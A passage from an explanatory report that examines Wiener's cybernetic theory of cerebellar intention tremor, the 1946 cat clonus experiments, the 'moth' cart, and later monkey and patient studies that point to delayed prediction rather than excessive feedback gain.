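The proposal also fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, which opens by recommending that scientists study an object through its inputs and outputs and leave its internal organisation aside. What the cerebellum does is a question about internal organisation. Two systems can behave alike but have quite different parts, as the paper says of machines and animals.

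Even the likeness is loose, because the swings in an unstable loop grow with time, while the patient's swings grow as his hand nears his mouth. Time and closeness to the mouth increase together during a single reach, but an examiner could separate them by asking the patient to stop halfway. If the swings kept growing there, the simple theory would fit. If they died down and returned only on the final approach, something about the loop would have to change near the target. Perhaps the patient relies more on his eyes as the movement requires more precision, but the 1943 paper offers no such explanation.

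The passage also leaves out the irregularity Holmes described and the patients who stopped short. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that a linear system oscillates as a smooth sine wave that grows, shrinks or stays the same size. An unstable loop could still produce an irregular tremor if the muscles contracted unevenly or several joints swung at once. But if the muscles contracted unevenly, that would account for part of the tremor, as Holmes had thought.

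### Three patients in *Cybernetics*

The chapter of *Cybernetics* that contains the stability test opens with two patients in a neurological clinic. The first watches the ground and his legs as he walks, and starts each step with a kick. He cannot stand blindfolded. He has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord that receives sensations. His brain no longer receives signals from his joints, muscles and soles about where his legs are, so he has to rely on his eyes and the balancing organs of his inner ear.

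The second patient seems well while he sits in his chair. When someone offers him a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then back past it, until the movement is only a violent oscillation. He has kept his sense of where his limbs are, as Hunt's patient had, but his cerebellum is injured. Wiener thought it likely that the cerebellum helps to proportion the muscles' response to signals from the limbs, and that a tremor may result when it fails to. Both men have ataxia, since their muscles are strong but they cannot organise their movements.

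The man with tabes is better evidence for feedback than the man with the tremor. He walks badly because he has lost sensation from his legs. His eyes partly make up for the loss, so he falls when blindfolded. This is close to an experiment, and it needs no comparison with machines. It shows that standing depends on information from the senses, but it doesn't show that an unstable feedback loop causes the other man's tremor.

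Later in the chapter, Wiener contrasted purpose tremor with the tremor of Parkinsonism. A patient with Parkinsonism typically shakes at rest and often shakes much less when he starts a definite task. Wiener noted that some surgeons with the disease managed to operate quite efficiently. He explained the difference by distinguishing voluntary feedback, which regulates a task by the amount that remains to be done, from postural feedbacks, which maintain general muscle tone. Voluntary feedback needs the support of the postural feedbacks. Because the cerebellar patient's tremor appears only when he tries to do something, Wiener held that cerebellar injury disturbs voluntary feedback. He classed Parkinsonism as a disease of the postural feedbacks and placed its origin in the brain stem.

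This division makes the theory hard to refute. Wiener could blame voluntary feedback for shaking in action and postural feedback for shaking at rest, and he gave no separate evidence that Parkinsonian tremor involves faulty feedback. Holmes's observations also make the division between voluntary and postural feedback less clear. Some of his cerebellar patients shook when they merely held both arms out, because the muscles supporting the arm kept failing and the patient kept voluntarily raising it again. A more regular tremor appeared when patients tried to keep a limb accurately in one position. Holding an arm still is both a posture and a voluntary task. Wiener did not claim to have settled this, and called finding where the different feedbacks lie in the nervous system one of the great tasks of physiological cybernetics.

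### Low damping, high gain or bad proportioning

The texts give three diagnoses of the cerebellar patient. The 1943 paper describes the feedback as "inadequately damped". The introduction to *Cybernetics* describes it as "excessive", which in the stability test means that the gain is too high. In the chapter on oscillation, the cerebellum fails to proportion the muscles' response. A simple model of an arm shows that these are different hypotheses rather than different wordings of the same one.

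Suppose that the muscles pull the hand towards its target with a force that is proportional to the error, while a resistance opposes the movement in proportion to its speed. Then

acceleration = k × error − c × velocity

where k stands for the gain and c for the damping. Let the hand start with values that make it swing about 2.9 times a second, each full swing being 28 per cent as large as the one before. The table shows what happens if one thing changes at a time.

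| Change to the arm | Size of each swing compared with the last | Swings per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2.9 |
| Half the damping | 53% | 3.0 |
| Four times the gain | 53% | 6.0 |
| A delay of just over a hundredth of a second | 53% | 3.0 |

An observer looking only at the size of the swings could not tell these faults apart. The observer could identify higher gain from the rate of the swings, because a stronger pull moves the hand back and forth faster. A short delay has almost the same effect as a loss of damping, as in Airy's theory of the vocal cords. A delay of a little over a fiftieth of a second would make the swings grow. Without delay, this model arm always settles eventually, so low damping or high gain alone would not produce the growing swings of the 1943 patient. Wiener mentioned delay when he explained the steering engine, but not when he diagnosed the patient.

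"Proportioning" is the vaguest of the diagnoses. It could mean that the muscles respond too strongly to an error. It could also mean that they respond properly to the hand's position but too little to its speed, which would leave the arm without damping, much like the torpedo before Whitehead added the pendulum. Or they might respond too weakly, which would make the hand slow instead of shaky. Because this diagnosis covers so many faults, it is more likely to be right than the others, but it also predicts less.

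According to *neurognostics answer*, a short biographical note, Holmes discovered that slight resistance to a moving limb reduced the patient's dysmetria, or misjudgement of distance. This finding does not show whether the arm lacks damping or its gain is too high, because added resistance should steady it in either case.

Holmes also found that dysmetria lessened when the patient moved faster. If late corrections cause dysmetria, faster movement should make it worse, but a very fast movement may end before any correction arrives. Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised such cases in animals. A frog strikes at a fly so quickly that signals from its eyes probably have no time to alter the strike. If the tremor comes from feedback, movements that fast should not show it.

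### How much did the tremor confirm?

Rosenblueth could search all of neurology for a match, and it included many tremors. Patients who shook while reaching might well have existed even if Wiener and Bigelow had been wrong about feedback, because uneven contractions or a rhythm arising in the brain could also make a hand shake. But they had asked specifically about overshooting and oscillation during a voluntary act, so the answer does count in their favour. A "no" would have done the hypothesis little harm, because they could have replied that the body has more than enough damping, or that no common injury disturbs the loop in this way.

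The tremor was already known when Wiener and Bigelow proposed their hypothesis. This need not count against the hypothesis if they arrived at it without the tremor in mind. But a successful prediction does not rule out other explanations. On Holmes's account, uneven muscle contractions carry the hand to the wrong place, and the correction also goes wrong because the same muscles make it. Similarly, a poor darts player may miss to the left, aim further right and then miss to the right. He is correcting his errors, but his misses need not grow, and their rhythm does not depend on a delay.

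Holmes's midbrain patients show that the look of a tremor reveals little about its cause. One, a 21-year-old man with a tumour, shook five to six times a second, and the rate did not seem to vary from one part of a limb to another. A thigh is far heavier than a finger, so if each had been hunting in its own loop, the thigh should probably have swung more slowly. The common rate suggests that a single rhythm in the brain was driving them all, although separate loops governed mainly by similar nerve delays might produce the same result. Either way, this tremor was more regular than the intention tremor that Wiener compared with a machine.

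A stricter check would have been to compare the tremor's frequency with the one the stability test predicts. A weight strapped to the patient's wrist should slow a tremor that comes from a loop through the arm, but should change a rhythm generated in the brain much less. Wiener made no such prediction for the cerebellar patient and gave no figures for the rate of the tremor or the delays in the arm. He and Rosenblueth regarded the 1943 paper as only a programme for a large body of experimental work, and they began that work with cats.

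## How did the cyberneticians test the comparison between tremor and hunting?

Rosenblueth moved to Mexico City in about 1944 to head the physiology laboratories of the National Institute of Cardiology. Wiener joined him there for ten weeks in 1945, and they studied how signals spread through heart muscle. When Wiener returned in the summer of 1946, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, they studied clonus, the rhythmic contraction of a stretched muscle, as a problem of nervous feedback. In some patients with brain or spinal cord damage, a doctor can produce clonus by pushing the foot sharply upward, and the foot then keeps beating.

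### A cat's thigh muscle on a lever

The cyberneticians tested the comparison on a cat's quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh that straightens the knee. When something stretches this muscle, sense organs inside it send impulses along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord. There the impulses cross a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, and excite a motor nerve that makes the muscle contract. The contraction relieves the stretch, the sense organs send fewer impulses, the muscle relaxes, and the load stretches it again. This is negative feedback because the contraction opposes the stretch. The loop can hunt because every stage takes time.

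Wiener described the experiment in the introduction to *Cybernetics*. He and Rosenblueth cut the muscle's attachment and fixed the muscle to a lever under a known tension. They recorded some contractions isometrically, holding the muscle's length fixed and measuring its force, and others isotonically, holding the load constant and measuring how far the muscle shortened. An oscillograph recorded the muscle's electrical changes at the same time.

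The experimenters decerebrated most of the cats under ether, disconnecting the cerebrum from the rest of the body, and later cut the spinal cord at chest level. In many cases they also gave strychnine, a poison that strengthens reflexes. They then loaded the muscle until a single tap would start a regular series of contractions. They recorded the cat's condition, the load, the frequency and size of the oscillation, and the level of tension around which it occurred.

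In terms of the stability test, strychnine probably raised the loop's gain, but the need for a tap suggests that the loop was not simply unstable. In an unstable linear loop, even the smallest disturbance grows, and a living muscle always has small disturbances. A muscle that stays still until someone taps it may be stable against small disturbances but not large ones. A linear theory cannot describe this kind of stability.

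### A prediction of 13.9 beats a second

The experimenters measured how single pulses passed through the parts of the loop. They then applied the methods from MacColl's textbook that engineers used to find the frequency at which a faulty servomechanism hunts. If a loop is linear, its response to a single pulse determines its response to a wave of any frequency. The engineer then looks for the frequency at which the parts together delay the wave by half a cycle, as in the stability test.

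The calculation gave about 13.9 oscillations a second. The observed frequencies ranged from 7 to 30 a second but were generally between about 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent "under the circumstances".

At 13.9 oscillations a second, each cycle lasts 72 milliseconds, so the delay around the loop must be about half that, or 36 milliseconds. An impulse travelling at 100 metres a second would take only 4 milliseconds to cover the roughly 40 centimetres from a cat's thigh to its spinal cord and back. On these rough figures, most of the delay comes from the muscle, its sense organs and the synapse, and little from the length of the nerves.

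This was a better test than the comparison with the cerebellar patient, because Wiener and Rosenblueth calculated a frequency from single pulses instead of adjusting the theory until it matched the clonus. A result of 3 or 60 a second would have counted against their theory.

The agreement is still loose. The fastest clonus they saw was more than four times as fast as the slowest, so the delay around the loop would have to range from about 17 to 71 thousandths of a second. Wiener predicted a single frequency near the middle of the observed frequencies, which leaves the extremes unexplained. It would have been more convincing to calculate a frequency for each cat and find that the cats with slower loops had slower clonus.

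### Why they took logarithms

The calculation needed one adjustment because servo engineers' methods apply to linear systems, and the reflex loop was far from linear when the experimenters described its activity in impulses per second in the motor nerve. This rate did not follow the smooth sine wave of a linear system, but its logarithm came much closer.

Suppose that a nerve's activity swings between 1 and 100 impulses a second, and that its base-10 logarithm follows a sine wave. The logarithm runs between 0 and 2, and its midpoint of 1 corresponds to 10 impulses a second. The nerve spends half of each cycle below 10 impulses a second and only about a quarter of it above 50. A plot of the impulse rate therefore has narrow peaks and broad valleys, while a plot of the logarithm is smooth and symmetrical.

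Wiener also had a physiological reason for using logarithms. He thought that when one nerve signal strengthens or weakens another, the effect is closer to multiplication than to addition. Partial inhibition, for example, multiplies activity by a small number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which linear methods can handle.

Wiener traced the multiplication to the synapse, which he described as a recorder of coincidences. The outgoing fibre fires only if enough impulses arrive within a short time. If a cell needs impulses from two fibres, and each independently supplies an impulse half the time, the cell fires a quarter of the time, because the probabilities multiply. Wiener also saw a connection with the Weber–Fechner law, under which the strength of a sensation grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, though he noted that the law is only a first approximation.

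Wiener described complete inhibition as multiplication by zero, but zero has no logarithm, so the logarithmic method cannot represent a motor nerve that falls silent between beats. It can only approximate one that nearly does. The adjustment was also justified partly by the shape of the oscillations that the theory had to explain, which makes the test a little less independent.

### The load that hardly mattered

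Wiener and Rosenblueth expected the load to affect the frequency more than it did. If the muscle and its load behaved like a weight on a spring, quadrupling the weight would halve the frequency. They concluded that the properties of the nerves, muscle, sense organs and synapse determined the frequency much more than anything else.

That conclusion is reasonable if the rhythm comes from the loop, but the observation does not show that it does. The handbook chapter *Tremor and Clonus* distinguishes mechanical, reflex and central oscillations, the last of which arise within the nervous system. A small effect of load counts against a mechanical oscillation, but it is also what one would expect if nerve cells in the spinal cord generated the rhythm and the muscle followed. To tell a reflex rhythm from a central one, an experimenter could cut the sensory nerve and see whether the motor nerve still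 fired in bursts. Wiener mentioned no such test in *Cybernetics*.

Later work on people makes the question harder. In *Clonus*, Walsh (1976) used an electric motor to study nine patients with sustained ankle clonus. A steady force bending the foot upward changed the size of the clonus but not its frequency, much as Wiener and Rosenblueth had found in the cat. A steady force is not the same as a heavier foot, though, so this alone is weak evidence about the effect of weight. When Walsh pushed the foot rhythmically, the clonus did not fall into step with the motor. The loop explanation has trouble accounting for this, because a push on the foot stretches the muscle and so enters the loop directly. If the push is strong enough and close to the loop's own rhythm, the clonus should fall into step with it. In some cases the muscle's electrical activity also continued rhythmically for some seconds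 after the steady force ended.

Patients with clonus differ from cats on strychnine, so Walsh's observations do not refute the 1946 calculation. They do suggest that a fair match in frequency was not enough to show where the rhythm came from.

### Timing in one place, gain in another

The frequency changed during clonus, and so did the muscle's basal tension, which drifted slowly, and the size of the oscillation, which drifted more slowly still. Wiener proposed to treat these changes by the method of secular perturbations, which physicists use for systems whose properties change gradually. It involves calculating the oscillation at each moment as if the loop's present properties were permanent, and then following those properties as they change.

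The timing suggested to Wiener that the main loop contained only two nerve cells in sequence, one sensory and one motor. But he thought longer and slower chains of cells, running much higher in the nervous system, might change how strongly this short loop amplified its signals. Strychnine, anaesthetics and decerebration might change it too.

The clonus work comes closest to the proposal about the cerebellum in the idea that one part of the nervous system can set the gain of a loop that runs through another. If it can, damage to the first part could make the second oscillate. But Wiener offered the idea as a strong suggestion, and the experiments could not show which higher part was responsible. After the experimenters cut the spinal cord at chest level, the cerebellum had no nervous connection to the thigh, so any clonus that remained did not depend on it.

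Clonus also lacks the purpose that had made the cerebellar patient interesting, because the cat was not trying to do anything. The stretch reflex tends to restore a muscle's length, but it involves no task such as picking up a pencil, and so no measure of how much of the task remains. A successful prediction of clonus would show that engineers' mathematics can describe a loop of nerve and muscle. Nobody could take that for granted in 1946, so it would be a substantial result, but applying it to voluntary movement still relied on analogy.

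### What became of the clonus paper

Rosenblueth and Wiener presented the results in the autumn of 1946 at one of the Macy meetings, a series of small conferences on feedback in New York, and at a meeting of the New York Academy of Sciences. They delayed publication because Wiener felt that they had worked too briefly and under too much pressure, and that the experiments should be repeated first. He planned to seek confirmation in the summer and autumn of 1947, and added that this "naturally might amount to a refutation".

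The second edition of *Cybernetics*, fourteen years later, still describes the repetition as under way and cites "unpublished articles on clonus". The paper, by Wiener, Rosenblueth and their colleague Juan García Ramos, was titled *Muscular clonus: Cybernetics and physiology*. It seems to have reached print only in 1985, twenty-one years after Wiener's death, when MIT Press published *Cybernetics, science, and society*, the fourth volume of his collected works. The paper is about 45 pages long, and the volume also includes a commentary by García Ramos.

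The delay was unusual for Wiener and Rosenblueth, who published joint papers on heart muscle, the electrical pulse in nerve fibres and synapses in the 1940s. However, clonus was not their only unfinished project. Syscoi's *Norbert Wiener papers* (2021) also lists their unpublished book, *Dynamics of the Nervous System*. For nearly forty years, most readers who wanted to check the cyberneticians' main experiment on a nervous feedback loop had only the few pages in Wiener's introduction, without the measurements behind the figure of 13.9.

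### The moth and the bedbug

Because clonus had no goal, Wiener turned to a machine that had one. In the late 1940s he discussed with Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), how to build a device that would demonstrate the theory of the two tremors. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener credited Henry Singleton with building it. A progress report from MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics lists Wiesner and Singleton in the same communication-theory group, and according to MIT News, Singleton built a digital correlator, a device for comparing signals, in 1949.

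The machine was a small three-wheeled cart. A motor drove the rear axle, and a tiller turned the single front wheel. Two photocells faced forward, one towards the left and one towards the right. Wiener called the cart the moth when it was set to steer towards the brighter side, and the bedbug when it was set to steer away from the light.

The steering worked in stages:

1. An electrical bridge, a circuit that compares two signals, measured the difference between the photocells. Reversing its output turned the moth into the bedbug.
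2. An adjustable amplifier strengthened this difference and sent it to a small motor, which moved one contact of a potentiometer, an electrical resistor with sliding contacts.
3. A second motor moved the other contact and the tiller together.
4. The potentiometer gave the difference between the positions of the two contacts. A second adjustable amplifier strengthened that difference and used it to drive the second motor, until the tiller matched the position set by the first.

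The cart has two loops, like the ship with a gyrocompass. An inner loop moves the tiller to a commanded angle, and an outer loop sets that angle by comparing the light on the cart's two sides. Turning the cart changes the light on its photocells, which completes the outer loop.

Wiener treated the outer loop as voluntary feedback because he saw a voluntary act as essentially a choice among tropisms, or automatic movements towards or away from a stimulus. He treated the inner loop as postural feedback. To imitate purpose tremor, the operator turned up the first amplifier, and the cart swung more and more widely from side to side as it sought or avoided the light. To imitate Parkinsonian tremor, the operator turned up the second amplifier, and the front wheel shook even in the dark, when the cart had nothing to pursue.

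The second imitation had to reproduce a tremor that fades when the patient starts to do something. Wiener proposed that the voluntary feedback opposes the postural feedback and so reduces it, perhaps below the level at which it oscillates. He wrote that this could be shown mathematically, but gave no calculation.

In principle, a purpose can reduce the machine's tremor. The second motor responds to the difference between the two contacts. Suppose the tiller shakes, the cart wobbles, and the changing light makes the first contact move in step with the second but half as far. The difference between the contacts is then half what it would have been in the dark, which effectively halves the gain of the inner loop, and the shaking may stop. If the first contact moved in the opposite direction, the difference would increase and the shaking would get worse. The effect of a purpose therefore depends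 on the timing of the outer loop at the frequency of the tremor, and Wiener gave no figures for that timing in the cart or in a patient.

The cart may also help explain why a cerebellar patient's swings grow as his hand nears his mouth. A lamp looks sixteen times as bright from one metre as from four, so the difference between the two photocells' outputs should increase as the cart approaches, unless the photocells or the amplifier reach their limits. This would raise the cart's effective gain, and a cart that steered steadily across a room might begin to hunt near the lamp. Wiener did not draw this comparison, and the cart does not show that a patient's gain rises in the same way.

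### A demonstration more than a test

In May 1950 Wiener brought the cart on stage in Boston, under the name Palomilla, before a student production of Karel Čapek's play about robots, *R.U.R.* Paul Mandel's review for the *Harvard Crimson*, reprinted in *1949 – Wiener's Moth "Palomilla"*, describes it following an assistant's flashlight, running into a curtain once and stalling often. Even when the cart worked, it was poor evidence about patients, because Singleton had built it to meet Wiener's request for an apparatus that "would act according to our theories". Any engineer could have predicted that it would hunt if the first amplifier was turned up far enough. But if the cart had failed to produce two tremors from two loops, that would have cast doubt on Wiener's explanation of Parkinsonism, which he had worked out only on paper.

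A successful test shows that such a mechanism can produce two kinds of shaking that look roughly like the patients', but not which mechanism the patients have or whether their fault is high gain, delay or lost damping.

Later writers matched the same model to different faults. Wiener held that the feedback was too large in both tremors. Masani's *Arturo Rosenblueth and Wiener's Work in Physiology* (1990) described the postural feedback in Parkinsonism as ineffective. The popular reference book *The Way Things Work* (1969) placed the Parkinsonian defect in the nerves that carry the feedback, and warned readers against assuming that the cart accurately simulated the body. If a model fits feedback that is too strong, too weak or badly transmitted, a doctor cannot use it to tell which fault a patient has.

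Photographs of the cart can also be misleading. In one, its track weaves down a corridor like a hunting machine's because, according to the web page that reproduces the picture, someone was walking backwards in front of the cart and moving a torch from side to side. A perfectly stable machine following the torch would have left a similar track, so the light has to stay still for a photograph to show purpose tremor.

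The United States Army Medical Corps photographed the moth to compare it with patients, and Wiener thought the pictures were useful for teaching army neurologists. He did not report how the frequency of the moth's swings compared with that of the patients' tremors, or how added weight or delay affected the swings. Results on weight and delay would have given the neurologists something to look for in a patient's arm.

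## Were they right about the tremor?

If cerebellar tremor comes from a feedback loop through the arm, a heavier arm should shake more slowly. Vilis and Hore tested this on monkeys in *Effects of Changes in Mechanical State of Limb on Cerebellar Intention Tremor* (1977), thirty-one years after the clonus experiments.

### Cooling the cerebellum

Cold stops nerve cells from passing on signals until they warm up, so an experimenter can compare the same animal with and without a working cerebellum, which Holmes could not do with wounded soldiers. V. B. Brooks and colleagues had used the method in 1973 on the dentate nucleus, one of several clusters of cells deep in the cerebellum that carry its output to the rest of the brain. Vilis and Hore also cooled the neighbouring interpositus nucleus and produced a stronger oscillation than earlier experimenters had seen.

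The experimenters implanted two thin probes in the brains of each of three monkeys. The monkeys had learned to swing a handle between two targets by bending the elbow, and to bring it back when a motor jolted it. At normal brain temperature, the monkeys did this with little or no overshoot. When the experimenters cooled the probes to 10°C, the forearm swung back and forth three to five times a second after quick movements and jolts, but not while the arm hung at rest. A monkey reaching for a piece of apple often missed it, and its arm swung irregularly as it tried to put the apple in its mouth. These movements closely resemble those of the 1943 patient with his glass of water.

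One monkey shook for many seconds, another shook moderately and the third hardly shook at all, so the detailed results come from two animals.

Vilis and Hore then changed the load on the handle. Extra mass slowed the tremor, and a load that pulled back like a spring made it faster. Friction made the swings smaller but hardly changed their rate. These results fit a feedback loop through the arm better than a rhythm generated in the brain. The muscles were also driving the arm. Activity in the biceps peaked 50 to 60 milliseconds before each peak of acceleration, and one monkey's tremor showed no sign of dying away. A passive weight on a spring would also slow down under a heavier load, but it would soon stop swinging.

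### Does a jolt reset the rhythm?

A second test is to jolt the arm at a random moment. If a clock in the brain drives the tremor, the swings should return to their original timing after the jolt. If each swing sets the timing of the next correction, the jolt should shift the timing of every later swing.

Vilis and Hore lined up 20 records of the tremor at the moment of the jolt and averaged them. Before the jolt, the swings cancelled out in the average, because the jolt had come at a different point in the cycle each time. After it, a clear oscillation appeared, so most of the swings were now timed to the jolt. A jolt against the arm's motion also made the tremor smaller. In Walsh's patients with clonus, by contrast, the rhythm did not follow his motor.

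The resetting was incomplete. In one record the swings ended up about half a cycle out of step with the average, which Vilis and Hore attributed to a weak jolt. Resetting also does not prove that the loop creates the rhythm, since a rhythm generator in the brain might shift too if it receives signals from the arm. But resetting and the effect of the loads are together good evidence that the arm helps to time the tremor.

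### Was the gain too high?

The same experiments count against Wiener's diagnosis of "excessive" feedback. When a jolt stretches a muscle, the muscle's electrical activity shows three early peaks, which in these monkeys came after about 20, 40 and 75 milliseconds. The first comes from a reflex through the spinal cord, and the later two probably involve the brain. If cooling had raised the gain of these loops, the peaks should have grown, but they did not.

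The responses barely changed in the monkey that shook most. Over more than a dozen experiments, the first peak stayed the same or grew slightly, and the later two stayed the same or shrank slightly. The first peak increased markedly in the monkey with moderate tremor, but across the three animals the size of the responses did not match the severity of the shaking.

The tremor's frequency is also evidence against a higher gain as the cause. A higher gain should make an arm swing faster, and the tremor did speed up when Vilis and Hore made the muscles work against a steady load, which raises the gain of their reflexes. Without cooling, the monkeys' arms occasionally made a few small swings, at five to seven a second. Cooling the cerebellum made the swings slower, which suggests a longer delay.

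This argument has a gap, because testing with sudden jolts shows only how the loop responds to sudden jolts. A loop could respond normally to those but too strongly to a swing that takes a third of a second. Vilis and Hore therefore limited their conclusion to gain as measured in their tests.

### Late braking

The early responses had arrived on time, so any extra delay had to lie later in the movement. Vilis and Hore (1980) looked for it there in *Central Neural Mechanisms Contributing to Cerebellar Tremor Produced by Limb Perturbations*. They again used three monkeys, apparently including the one that had shaken most in 1977, and rewarded them for bringing the handle back quickly after a jolt. As the probes cooled, the swings grew larger and more numerous, and slowed from 6–8 per second to 3–5. Warming the probes reversed these changes. But the strong tremor had appeared only after some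 weeks of experiments, so repeated cooling may also have done lasting damage.

The recordings show how one swing led to the next:

1. The jolt pushed the forearm away and stretched a muscle, which pulled the arm back.
2. Normally, the opposing muscle began to brake this return 70 to 100 milliseconds after the jolt, at about the moment when the return began to stretch it.
3. With the cerebellum cold, the brake came on later, and the arm overshot.
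4. The brake also stayed on too long and threw the arm back the other way, where the first muscle was late in its turn.

Vilis and Hore also recorded from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends movement commands to the spinal cord. Of 74 cells that responded clearly to the jolt, 24 closely followed the activity of one muscle. In 17 of those 24, cooling delayed the response linked to braking. Before cooling, these cells often fired before the braking muscle began to stretch, so they could not have been reacting to the stretch. With cooling, they fired only once the stretch was under way.

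Vilis and Hore concluded that the cerebellum normally predicts for the motor cortex when to brake the arm. It might calculate the timing from the arm's current speed, much as Whitehead's pendulum let a torpedo level off before it reached its set depth, or it might learn the timing through practice. Without the prediction, the motor cortex has to wait for feedback from the muscle.

*Cerebellar syndromes*, a review of the clinical signs, describes the same fault in patients. When a healthy person bends the elbow quickly, the triceps begins to brake before the movement stretches it. In these patients, the biceps stops late, the triceps starts late, and the two muscles then alternate. Elble, Schieber and Thach (1984), in *Activity of muscle spindles, motor cortex and cerebellar nuclei during action tremor*, found further signs of a loop in one rhesus monkey. Repeated electrode insertions into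 its cerebellar nuclei had turned a normal fine tremor of 11 to 13 swings a second into a much larger one of five to seven. Sense organs in the muscles and cells in the motor cortex and interpositus nucleus fired in time with the shaking, but cells in the dentate nucleus did not.

### The forward-model account

By the 1990s many researchers described the cerebellum's prediction as a forward model, which estimates the effect of a command before the senses report it. In 1993 the physiologist Chris Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum works as a Smith predictor, a kind of controller that the engineer Otto Smith devised in the 1950s for industrial processes with long delays. A Smith predictor is a fuller version of the air conditioner that keeps a record of its last action.

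A Smith predictor makes two predictions, one of where the hand is now and one of what the late sensory report should show. It combines them with the report itself:

estimated position now = predicted position now + (late report − predicted late report)

Suppose a hand is moving towards a cup 30 centimetres away. The model estimates that the hand is now at 20 centimetres and predicts that the late report will show 12. If the report shows 12, the estimate stays at 20. If it shows 10, the hand is 2 centimetres behind the prediction, and the estimate drops to 18. The brain then tries to cover the remaining 12 centimetres. Without the model, the brain would treat the report of 10 as current and try to cover 20 centimetres, so the hand would overshoot.

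When the forward model is accurate, the controller can act as if the loop had no delay, so it can safely use a high gain. If the model is lost, the delay returns, and the same gain may be too high. The forward-model account therefore keeps the feedback loop but explains its failure differently. The patient's corrections may be no stronger than anyone else's, but they are based on old information.

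The cerebellum needs both a copy of the outgoing command and sensory information to predict where a limb will be. Kakei and colleagues note that it receives both, but largely in separate regions, so the anatomy alone doesn't show whether it makes such predictions. They also cite their own recordings, in which activity in the dentate nucleus carried information about signals that reached the cerebellum up to 200 milliseconds later.

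### How late are patients' corrections?

Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, compared 11 patients with 11 healthy people of similar age to investigate the patients' impaired prediction. Participants bent their elbow to keep a cursor on a target, whose path combined 15 different sine waves so that nobody could predict it. In some trials the cursor moved 35 per cent more or 35 per cent less than the hand. Both groups adjusted their movements by similar amounts, which suggests that the patients could use visual feedback about as well as the healthy participants.

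Zimmet and colleagues then compared mathematical models of the participants' tracking. In the four best models, both groups had the same gain, but information about the participant's own hand arrived 141 to 183 milliseconds late in patients and without delay in healthy people. Nerve signals always take time, so the researchers took the lack of delay as a sign that healthy people predict where their hand is. They described healthy people as having a Smith predictor that the patients lack.

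They also tried to help patients by shifting the cursor in proportion to the arm's acceleration. When they tuned the shift for each patient, the first movement ended closer to the target. In the one patient whose movements they show in detail, the hand still oscillated around the target, so correcting the first overshoot is not enough to stop the tremor.

*Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a later preprint from the same group, reports tests of 17 patients and 18 healthy people. The researchers posted virtual-reality equipment to the participants' homes and had them follow a target with the whole arm. The cursor jittered unpredictably around the hand's true position, which let the researchers separate feedback control, the response to a visible error, from feedforward control, the response to the target's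 movement.

| Measurement | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback delay | 144 ms | 123 ms |
| Feedback gain | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Feedforward delay | 245 ms | 185 ms |

The patients' gain was lower than normal, the opposite of what Wiener's diagnosis predicts. When Cao and colleagues gave simulated patients the healthy group's gain, tracking became slightly worse. They suggest the lower gain compensates for the longer delay by keeping the loop further from instability.

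The feedback delay of 123 milliseconds in healthy people seems to contradict the delay of zero that the group reported in 2020. The random jitter of the cursor in 2025 probably explains the difference. A forward model can predict where a hand will go but not where the jitter will move the cursor, so even healthy people had to wait for visual feedback. If so, patients are only 21 milliseconds slower when prediction can't help anyone, but they may be at a much larger disadvantage when they reach for a real cup.

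Kakei and colleagues report a gap of that larger size. In their wrist-tracking task, the slow, predictive part of the movement lagged behind the target by 66 milliseconds in 13 healthy people and by 172 milliseconds in 19 patients. Someone who waited to see where the target had gone would lag by more than 66 milliseconds.

In *Intention tremor and deficits of sensory feedback control in multiple sclerosis*, Heenan, Scheidt and colleagues (2014) measured both delays and tremor in eight patients and compared them with eight healthy people. The patients took 647 milliseconds on average to respond to what they saw, compared with 451 for the healthy people. They took 202 milliseconds to respond to forces on the arm, compared with 175, but that difference could easily be chance. The patients' tremor ranged from 2.4 to 5.0 swings a second and averaged 3.4.

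This study gives Wiener's diagnosis a little support, because two of the gains in the fitted model were higher in the patients. One of them, the response to the error's rate of change, was higher in patients with longer visual delays, so the increase may be an attempt to compensate for the delay. The patients' internal models of the arm's mechanics were also inaccurate, more so in those with worse tremor. But when Heenan and colleagues removed this mismatch from a simulation of one patient, the simulated reach became slower and less accurate. Some of what looks like damage may therefore be adaptation. Multiple sclerosis also injures many parts of the nervous system, so the study can't isolate the role of the cerebellum.

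### Which loop is swinging?

These delays make possible the frequency check that Wiener never made for the cerebellar patient. The rough calculation below was made for this report and is not a result from any of the studies. It uses the rule that when a loop's corrections build up over time and the loop is at the edge of instability, each full cycle of its oscillation takes four times the delay.

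| Loop | Delay | Predicted swings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, patients with ataxia | 144 ms | 1.7 |
| Vision, patients with multiple sclerosis | 647 ms | 0.4 |
| Sensation from the arm, patients with multiple sclerosis | 202 ms | 1.2 |
| Second muscle response, monkeys | 40 ms | 6.3 |
| Third muscle response, monkeys | 75 ms | 3.3 |

The cooled monkeys shook three to five times a second, and Kakei and colleagues report that intention tremor in people is mostly under five swings a second. The ataxia patients' visual loop, at 1.7 swings a second, looks too slow. By the same rule, a tremor of three to five swings a second needs a delay of only 50 to 83 milliseconds.

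The predicted frequency depends on how many delays a swing takes. In a loop with a pure delay and no build-up, a swing takes two delays, so a delay of 144 milliseconds would give 3.5 swings a second, well within the measured range. The loop that Cao and colleagues fitted lies between this case and one where corrections build up without leaking away, because its corrections do both. Frequency alone therefore doesn't rule out vision in the ataxia patients. In the patients with multiple sclerosis, even two delays per swing would give only 0.8 swings a second for vision.

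The gain is another reason to doubt that the visual loop causes the tremor. With the patients' delays in the 2020 models, a steady oscillation would need a gain of about 9 to 11 per second. Zimmet and colleagues' fitted models had gains of only 2.5 to 2.8, a quarter to a third of that. At those gains, each full swing would be less than a thousandth the size of the one before, so no tremor would be noticeable.

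So the slow loop through the eyes probably does not keep the arm swinging. A faster loop, through the sense organs in the muscles and perhaps the motor cortex, is a better candidate. The table's figure of 3.3 is weak evidence, though. The 75 milliseconds cover only the time until the muscle becomes electrically active, and the muscle needs more time to move the arm. Monkeys also have shorter arms than people, and the tracking studies tested different people from those whose tremor Heenan and colleagues measured.

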